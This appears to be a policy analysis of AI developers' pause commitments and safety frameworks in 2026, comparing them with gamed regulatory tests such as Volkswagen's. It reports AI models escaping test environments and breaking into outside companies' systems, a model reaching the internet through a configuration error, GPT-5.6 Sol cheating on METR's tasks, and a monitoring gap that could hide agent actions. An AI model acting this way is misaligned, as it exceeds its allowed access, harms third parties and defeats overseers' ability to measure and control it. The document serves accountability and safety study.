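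This explains why the thresholds failed to persuade governments, but it is a weaker reason to drop the promise. Under version 2, Anthropic was supposed to act unless it could show that a model was clearly below the threshold. It did so in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 without proof that its models were dangerous. Uncertainty becomes a serious problem when the precaution is very expensive. A company may accept an inconvenient filter because of a possible danger, but will be much less willing to pause for two years.

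The threshold for AI research shows how hard the measurement can be. Under version 3.4, a developer crosses it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A developer also crosses it if AI capabilities are improving, or are expected to improve, at twice the pace they would without AI's help, and automated research is plausibly a major cause. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and makes each unit three times as effective, for a ninefold gain. Twice the pace means two such years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The pace used for comparison must be at least as fast as the best sustained progress before AI contributed much to research.

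METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's progress in autumn 2026 with access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR estimated capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic would be well short of the threshold at the low end of that range and far past it at the high end. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

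Anthropic has also kept changing this definition, in April and again in July 2026. The July change specified that the threshold does not apply if AI tools speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. By then, crossing the threshold no longer triggered a general pause, so the company had less to gain from changing the definition. This suggests that at least part of the difficulty of defining the threshold is real.

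### The incentive not to declare a threshold

A costly trigger also gives a developer a reason to deny having reached it. Suppose Acme's testers think there is a 60% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. The board has little reason to object if declaring this means writing a report that costs $1 million. But if it means a halt that costs $4.5 billion, someone will keep asking for more tests until one produces a more convenient result, and this can happen without anyone lying. Karnofsky worried that under the old policy Anthropic would constantly have to argue that its models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards were sufficient, and that this would distort its own understanding of the risk.

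The events of November 2026 fit this argument. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to its prospectus, dated 10 November, in which the company said it had determined "that we have met this threshold", based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Such a declaration could have led to a pause under version 2, but it did not under version 3.4.

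But the trigger's lighter consequences are not the only possible explanation. AI research had accelerated, and companies have legal reasons not to mislead investors in a prospectus. Anthropic also faced outside pressure. Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then.

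METR's review suggests another way to solve the problem. The incentive arises because the developer that pays for the pause also decides whether it is due. If an outside organisation decided, the pause could stay expensive without giving the testers a reason to ignore signs that it is due. The developer would have to share a lot of data, and the public would have to trust the outside organisation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help others to speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

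### A promise made for this pressure

Critics reply that Anthropic made the promise for exactly this situation, since it was well known in 2023 that AI was competitive and that stopping would be expensive. They argue that a promise to pause is useful only if the developer keeps it when it would rather continue, so a promise that Anthropic can withdraw at that point was never much use.

Karnofsky defends the withdrawal by saying Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals did not follow. He also says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted companies to build better safeguards, try out practices that could later become law, and agree about the risks. But he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and wishes the first policy had not encouraged that impression so much.

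Both sides are partly right. A careful reader could have found the exit clause. But at the top of the document, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards, while Williams and Freund found the exit clause in a footnote. They say that many people thought the pause was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. As with OpenAI and its compute pledge, Anthropic benefited as soon as people believed its promise, years before it had to keep it.

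In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the dropped commitments among his reasons for doubting Anthropic. Amodei responded by citing decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for its principles, but weaker evidence that it will keep a particular promise, because it made each decision when the occasion arose.

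Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the Risk Reports, particularly for models the public cannot use. Their main worries are that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will weaken their promises without becoming more open in return.

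The argument for honesty is partly convincing, because if Anthropic was never going to pause, governments are better off knowing. But even a promise that a company will probably break makes it more embarrassing not to pause, and a 10% chance of a pause may be worth having if the danger is great enough. A Risk Report also protects people only if someone acts on it, since Anthropic could publish a candid report that its models are dangerous and release them the same day.

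### What Anthropic did without a binding pause

Anthropic slowed some of its work in 2026 even though no threshold required it to. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error. Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

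The halt and the training pause restricted what Anthropic did, much as a conditional pause would have, but they followed an accident and covered only part of its work. Moving the engineers changed an input, the number of people available to protect systems, but did not commit Anthropic to any level of protection.

In November Anthropic went further and postponed the start of training for its next major model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet before training. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.

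The six-week delay is the best evidence against the view that Anthropic would never slow down alone. Six weeks is substantial because, according to Amodei, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay also resembles the old promise, since Anthropic held back a model until it could meet a higher standard. But Anthropic chose both the standard and the length of the delay, and it can change either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and says that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop". This is still a kind of conditional pause, but it now depends on what the company's leaders believe.

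Anthropic also said that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This shows that people did a lot of work, but not how secure the systems now are, because a thief needs only one remaining flaw that works. The fixes would cover about 90% of the problems if there were 20,000 to begin with, but only about 9% if there were 200,000.

Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this, because Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. They could confirm when a training run starts and whether the transferred staff are working on security. In their analysis of version 3.0, Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. A spending pledge tied to specific results in this way is more useful than a pledge to spend a share of the budget.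 Without one, Anthropic can move those engineers back to building models at any time.

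## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic had already withdrawn its general promise to pause when it announced in November 2026 that it had reached one of its most serious thresholds. OpenAI's safety framework still contained the words "halt further development" on 7 August, when the company said it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached Critical, the framework's highest level of danger. OpenAI stopped part of its work on Astra, then released the model on 3 September. The company also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks that summer.

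Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends partly on what counts as an adequate safeguard at the Critical level, which the company had not defined when it made the promise.

### What OpenAI promised in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December of that year, three months after Anthropic's policy. OpenAI would grade each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity, both before and after adding protections. It would release a model only if its score with protections was medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was high or below. If a model scored critical even with protections, OpenAI could work to make it safer but not more capable.

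In April 2025 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this scheme. The table compares the rules for cybersecurity.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A model is Critical if it can, without human help, exploit unknown flaws | "across all software projects" | in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Or if it can | Plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal | The same |
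| To continue development | Risk after protections must be high or lower | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk; OpenAI halts until it has specified a Critical standard for them |
| To release | Risk after protections must be medium or lower | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible |
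| If a rival is careless | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under conditions |

The newer definition of Critical is easier to meet, because a model could break into many well-protected systems even if no model ever breaks into every piece of software in the world. In this respect OpenAI made its promise stricter, since its duties at the Critical level begin sooner.

OpenAI's promise about safeguards became vaguer. In 2023 the company planned to rerun its tests of dangerous abilities on the model with safeguards in place and see whether the score fell. An auditor could in principle reproduce a fall from critical to high. In 2025 OpenAI called this method "flawed", probably because a model that refuses a tester's questions can look harmless even if an attacker could easily get past the refusals. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately, which is a more sensible method, but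 it no longer has a score for deciding when the risk is low enough.

Read literally, the instruction to halt lasts until OpenAI has *specified* safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which it could do by writing a document. Other parts of the framework require OpenAI to have safeguards in place during development, so writing the standard would not be enough to resume. The framework's detailed lists of safeguards and security controls cover only the High level, one step below Critical, so in August 2026 OpenAI had to decide what Critical safeguards should look like when it already had a model that might need them.

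### Who decides

An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk or decide without the group. The same person appoints the group's members to one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, can reverse the decision. All of these people work for OpenAI or sit on its board, so for two of the six questions about any promise, who measures and who judges, the answer is OpenAI itself.

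The exit clause applies if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards, but it must first rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that OpenAI would "still keep safeguards at a level more protective" than the rival's. This limit is useful because, if every developer followed it, a race between them could not lower OpenAI's safeguards to the level of the most careless developer's.

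A less visible provision may matter more. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival has released a model that can do everything Astra can, Astra adds less risk, and the group can accept weaker safeguards for it without using the exit clause or announcing anything. OpenAI did not invoke the exit clause in either of its August posts about Astra, but outsiders cannot tell how much weight the group gave to rivals' models.

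### The July intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. Astra was not involved.

OpenAI responded by stopping its researchers from using its most advanced models in its research clusters for any task in which the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the tasks one by one and let some resume under tighter controls. No capability threshold required this, because OpenAI had assessed Sol at High.

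There is a reasonable argument that this assessment was wrong and that OpenAI had already crossed the Critical threshold in July. A model that breaks out of a test and into a real company seems close to meeting the second part of the definition, which covers carrying out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. The counterargument is that the definition also requires a well-protected target and a novel strategy, and that one successful break-in does not show what a model can do in general. OpenAI had the logs and made the decision itself. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says only that "previous models", including Sol, were at High, and does not discuss the unnamed model separately.

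Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends partly on whether the unnamed model was Critical. If it was, OpenAI was obliged to have stronger safeguards in place during its development, before the public had heard of Astra.

### Astra in August

The 7 August announcement followed a few days of tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the finding was preliminary and not yet a classification. OpenAI acted before classifying the model, which is how a conditional pause should work when tests are unclear. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a system that takes actions by itself), and promised to bring in government agencies and outside safety organisations for testing.

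Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. Axios' later article, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model's release specifically because of cyber risks.

But OpenAI slowed development of Astra without halting it, and work that met the new requirements could continue. This is consistent with the framework if those requirements amounted to a Critical standard, because the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified one. If they did not, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra, at least once it concluded that the model was Critical. OpenAI described many of the requirements publicly but did not publish a complete Critical standard, so readers cannot tell which case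 applied.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave more detail. Some Astra training and tests now met the requirements, but "a significant number of workloads" were still on hold. For two weeks, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models intended for release. The company described this pause in the past tense and gave no start or end date, which would make it hard to check.

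OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold for longer. The company wanted to test its safeguards in smaller runs first and collect "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models behave as intended. It did not say how much evidence would be enough or when the run might begin.

Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that work would stay paused for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Because the pause is conditional and applies to individual pieces of work, every researcher who wants to run an experiment has a personal reason to help build the safeguards. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment research into the new secure environments first, giving safety teams a priority over product teams that the Superalignment team did not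 have in 2023.

### Critical on Tuesday, released on Thursday

OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Two days later, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber abilities restricted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly released, and says OpenAI had greatly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

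OpenAI had been preparing safeguards for a Critical model since at least 7 August, so the two days were less reckless than they sound. Outsiders cannot check whether the safeguards were good enough. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI would have needed to bring Astra's risk down two levels, from critical to medium, before releasing it. It might have managed that, because that framework allowed for restricting access to trusted users as a possible protection. Under the 2025 wording, OpenAI needed only the Safety Advisory Group to find the risk "sufficiently" small and the chief executive to agree.

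The timing is also somewhat suspicious. OpenAI formally declared Astra Critical only two days before releasing it, after more than three weeks in which some work on the model had continued. If it had made the declaration in early August, it would have found it harder to justify continuing development at all. But OpenAI disclosed its doubts on 7 August, when it could have asked for more tests and said nothing. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky worried that a burdensome trigger would push a developer to deny having reached it, and OpenAI did not do that. One likely reason is that the trigger was less burdensome than it looked, since OpenAI could decide for itself how much work to stop and when to restart it.

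### The September pause and the model OpenAI held back

On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get around network restrictions and gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, that OpenAI fixed them, and that training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

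This pause covered more of OpenAI's work than the one in August. It also had a clearer condition for restarting, since the company tried to break its own defences and repaired what failed, but OpenAI ran the test and judged the result itself. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that neither group had verified the fixes.

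In late September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

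OpenAI's decision to hold back a finished model is the strongest evidence from 2026 that its internal tests can stop a release, because such a delay is costly, particularly with a rival as close as Anthropic. But OpenAI set both the tests and the pass mark. Whatever its safety framework says, it also has reason to avoid selling a product that lies about its work, because customers would notice.

### What caused each step

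| Step | Most likely cause | Why |
|---|---|---|
| July: limits on models that can run code or reach the internet | The intrusion | They began immediately afterwards, and OpenAI rated Sol below Critical |
| 7 August: some Astra work stopped | The written promise | OpenAI acted on a test result and named the Critical threshold |
| August: two-week pause and largest run on hold | Both | OpenAI cited both, and the pause covered its "latest models", not only Astra |
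| September: 11-day stop | A new incident | It followed a model's escape to the internet |
| September: GPT-6.1 Astra held back | Poor test results | OpenAI cited the model's behaviour, not a capability threshold |

The written promise was probably the main reason for the second step. Without a definition of Critical, OpenAI would have had less reason to test Astra for it and no obvious occasion to tell the public. But the intrusion at Hugging Face only weeks earlier had shown that the old security was too weak. Without that intrusion, OpenAI might have asked less of the teams working on Astra, even if the model had reached the same scores.

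It is hard to tell how far the two-week pause was due to OpenAI's promise and how far to the incident. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the pause to the model that escaped its test environment. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI named both the incident and Astra's abilities, and maintained that its new measures were not solely a response to the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI also has some interest in saying it, because following its own policy sounds better than reacting after its models broke into another company.

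Outside pressure is the hardest cause to assess. The Free Press Journal describes growing scrutiny of AI developers over such incidents, but nobody has produced evidence that a regulator, customer or investor demanded any of these pauses. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its stock market listing until the following year, so another break-in could have been very expensive. But the same investors also want new products, so commercial pressure can explain a short pause and a quick restart about equally well.

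Together, the incidents influenced OpenAI's decisions more than its promise did. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing all its most capable models, though no threshold required it to. This is somewhat discouraging for conditional pauses, which are meant to make a developer stop before something goes wrong. The August finding on Astra is the only case here in which a developer slowed down because of a model's capabilities rather than something a model had already done.

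### Rules under revision while they applied

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. That would have been the natural time to define Critical safeguards, because no finished model would have been waiting for release. But OpenAI designated Astra Critical before updating the framework. On 18 August, 11 days after applying the existing version to Astra, it announced that it would "evolve" the framework.

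A developer that sets the standard late has an incentive to choose one that its current model can meet. Anthropic faced a similar incentive when it narrowed its security standard in May 2025. In OpenAI's defence, its old framework contained no detailed Critical standard, so the company had to write something, and the new requirements were clearly stricter than its earlier practice. OpenAI said they caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The public can see that OpenAI raised its standards in August but cannot tell whether it raised them enough for a Critical model.

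On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, such as keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The guidelines did not cover the use of models inside the company or by customers. OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) followed on 18 November and covers research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI also trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and says it has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

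The ban on live internet access is a means standard, and a fairly good one, because an embedded evaluator could check it on any given day without deciding what "sufficiently minimize" means. The role of the Safety Advisory Group is less clear than before. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every release the framework covers, but in November OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. This may just be loose drafting in a blog post, but it would be a real change if the same wording appeared in a framework.

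As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, is a separate document about legal duties. Anyone assessing OpenAI has to combine the April 2025 text with several posts, some of which describe current practice without promising to continue it. On 30 November the company also proposed that leading developers prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies do not lose out commercially, as РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports. In 2023, OpenAI promised to do something close to this on its own.

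### What the monitoring rule requires

The most concrete new requirement is monitoring. Before August, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or use in which a model had tools. Since then, it has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, the rule covers every use with tools.

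The system works in stages:

1. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it processes.
2. If they find something suspicious, larger AI systems read the model's reasoning and actions and look for theft of data, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble.
4. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

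A pause could therefore come an hour after the first warning, even if everybody does their job. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so staff would spend most of that hour finding the problem and deciding what to do.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying records of the July intrusion. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since OpenAI built the new safeguards after the incident and knew what they needed to catch. The September escape is a better test because nobody had planned it. The system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing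 the alert three minutes later, but the model had already reached the internet by then.

### A fifth of what?

OpenAI estimates that all this checking takes computing power equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and says the figure varies a lot between tasks. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. This figure could be confused with the 2023 compute pledge, which was also 20%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, shortens it to "about 20% of compute overhead", which a reader could easily take to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power.

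The real share is much smaller. Acme, for example, uses 600 of its 1,000 units of compute to serve customers and 400 for training and research. Reinforcement learning includes a lot of inference, because the model has to attempt each task before Acme can reward it, but Acme also uses compute to update the weights and for other training. If 150 of the 400 units go to inference that falls under the monitoring rule, monitoring takes compute equal to 20% of that, or 30 units, which is 3% of Acme's total.

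If Acme extends the rule to 400 of the units it uses for customers, it monitors 550 units and uses 110 to do so, or 11% of the total. OpenAI has been moving in this direction, since by November it was monitoring its most advanced models in most internal and external settings. Even a company that only ran monitored models could not reach 20%, because the models and monitors would have to share the same 1,000 units, with about 833 for the models and 167, or 17%, for the monitors.

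### Why a safeguard can cost more than a pledge

A small share of OpenAI's capacity can still be more than OpenAI owes under its pledge. In the earlier illustration, its capacity reached 27 units in the pledge's fourth year, from July 2026 to July 2027. On the weakest reading of the pledge, OpenAI owes a single block of 0.2 units over all four years.

If a tenth of the fourth year's computing, 2.7 units, goes to monitored inference, monitoring uses 0.54 units in that year alone. That is almost three times the 0.2 units that the weakest reading of the pledge requires over all four years. Monitoring would use more than 0.2 units once monitored inference exceeded 1 unit, or about 4% of the year's computing. These figures are invented, and a stronger pledge would easily reverse the result. A pledge of a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, for example, would require 5.4 units in the fourth year, ten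 times what monitoring uses.

The safeguard rule has two advantages over the pledge. The resources it requires grow with the activity that creates the danger, so OpenAI cannot outgrow the rule as it can a fixed amount of compute from 2023. The rule also bars the work from going ahead without the safeguard. Managers could refuse the Superalignment team's requests for chips and carry on training models, but if they refuse chips for monitoring now, they are supposed to stop the training.

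Unlike a required spending share, this kind of rule also rewards efficiency. If engineers halve the compute the monitors use without making them worse, OpenAI saves compute and still complies.

But monitoring is different from the work OpenAI promised in 2023. It can catch a model that misbehaves in ways the detectors recognise, but it does little to explain how to build a model much smarter than people that does not misbehave in the first place, which was the Superalignment team's problem. OpenAI could also count the same compute twice, because its leaders have said that the 2023 pledge covers safety work across the whole company, which could include monitoring. In the illustration, one year of monitoring would fulfil the weakest version of the pledge without any new alignment research.

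OpenAI has published target times for alerts and decisions under its monitoring rule, but no minimum share of dangerous actions that the monitors must catch. It could meet the targets with cheaper detectors that miss more, and its records would still show fast responses to every alert. A minimum catch rate, tested by people outside the company using attacks that OpenAI has not seen, would make the rule much harder to satisfy without effective monitors.

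## Tests that can be passed without the result, in diesel engines and in AI

A minimum catch rate for OpenAI's monitors would be a performance standard, and firms have often passed the tests in such standards without achieving the result the regulator wanted. Coglianese (2017) warned in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that performance standards can work badly when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor the result. Most of the severe risks from AI fit that description.

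A standard can also fail without fraud. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese also describes firms that obey the letter of a limit in whatever way suits them but do little for its purpose. Sometimes the standard itself is too narrow. American regulators once required medicine bottles that children could not open, but adults struggled with them too, and many left them open, which made poisoning more likely. Regulators also tested early air bags with dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed endangered children and smaller adults.

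### How Volkswagen passed

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited how much nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that harms the lungs, a diesel car could emit per mile. To get a model approved, the manufacturer had to meet the limit in a laboratory test, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect this schedule and to control the pollutant fully during the test but much less on the road. The company evaded the limit this way for seven years.

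The motive was commercial. Some diesel cars catch nitrogen oxide in a trap and inject extra diesel to clean it when it is full. AEI, a Washington think tank, explains that this fuel does not power the engine, so the car loses fuel economy and performance. Drivers notice these losses, but they can't see how much nitrogen oxide their cars emit.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap in 2014. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had hired them to test diesel cars sold in the United States and expected the cars to do well. The researchers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on public roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Regulators then ran their own tests, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. The EPA said the company's cars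 emitted up to 40 times the limit.

In 1998 the EPA sued the leading makers of heavy diesel engines, who agreed to pay $83 million, as Coglianese and Nash recount in the Yale Journal on Regulation. The laboratory test for these engines averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, the engines passed, but after a while on the road their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to make them more responsive. The Mercatus Center, a think tank, advises agencies to plan compliance testing clearly and to consider large penalties where evasion is likely or costly. AI developers' voluntary promises usually come without clear plans for compliance testing or large penalties.

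A second measurement, made in real conditions and outside the manufacturer's control, exposed Volkswagen. Anyone can rent a diesel car to test it, but outside testers depend on the developer for access to an unreleased AI model. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the "railfree" version it used, and OpenAI's lawyers had to approve the published account. METR (2026) said it changed no conclusions after their review, but warned readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

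### Houses that passed and then leaked

The problem with New Zealand's leaking houses was instead that builders got approval while the walls still looked sound, and water then took years to rot the frames. The Regulatory Review article on Volkswagen puts the number of leaky and mouldy buildings at up to nearly 90,000. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) cite a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate of $11.3 billion in financial liability, or roughly $126,000 per building at that upper count. They report that earlier reviews had blamed the performance-based law itself.

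A delay like this multiplies the damage. If rot takes five years to show and builders put up 8,000 faulty houses a year, 40,000 are standing before anyone sees the first failure. Customers complain about some faults in AI models within days, but a company could take months to discover that someone had stolen a model's weights, and it could not get them back.

Something similar but milder happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when a long-running model failed during internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and turned the failures into new tests. It found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. This is a good way to improve tests, but it only works after a failure, so it is a poor basis for a promise to stop before the first catastrophe.

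### Three time horizons for one model

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known AI evaluations that could serve as a yardstick. METR records how long skilled people need for a range of software tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. A time horizon of two hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

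Sol cheated on these tasks at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, it hid code in a preliminary submission to reveal information about the secret tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to treat the attempts in which Sol cheated, and the choice greatly changed the result. The last column applies a hypothetical promise to pause at 40 hours, one working week.

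| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Under a 40-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Continue |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Pause |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | No interval given | Pause |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest of METR's three figures puts Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest, 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the highest figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

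METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring useful work, because a model that steals the answer has not done the task. It makes less sense for a danger trigger, because a model that cheats more often gets a shorter time horizon, which would leave its developer further from having to pause. Finding a way into hidden files is also a skill that a cybersecurity threshold should cover. But counting every cheat as a success would credit Sol with weeks of work when it had only found a shortcut.

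A developer that ties a promise to this score would have to specify in advance how to treat cheating and what happens if the interval contains the threshold. Without such rules, a developer that wants to avoid a pause can choose whichever of the three readings suits it after the fact, since there are arguments for each. METR itself relied on broader evidence, including other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI, to conclude that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

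### Two scores on the same day

The non-profit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a model into unfamiliar games and lets it work out the rules. In September 2026, it published results for GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%, and neither involved cheating.

The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse its work. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the other harness even with its reasoning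 effort set to none, 34 points above its score in the standard harness at maximum effort.

Astra was not a special case. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it tripled Sol's score by keeping the model's reasoning and turning on the same kind of compression. TNW admits that its own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

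Nobody has promised to pause at a score on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well a model learns new games rather than how dangerous it is. But if a developer had set a trigger at 80%, it could have honestly reported 62.7% and continued. The standard harness is better for comparing models, because every model is tested the same way. A trigger for danger should use the strongest set-up the testers can find, because attackers will look for it too. Somebody may still invent a better harness after the model's release, so the threshold should be set some margin below the level that would be dangerous.

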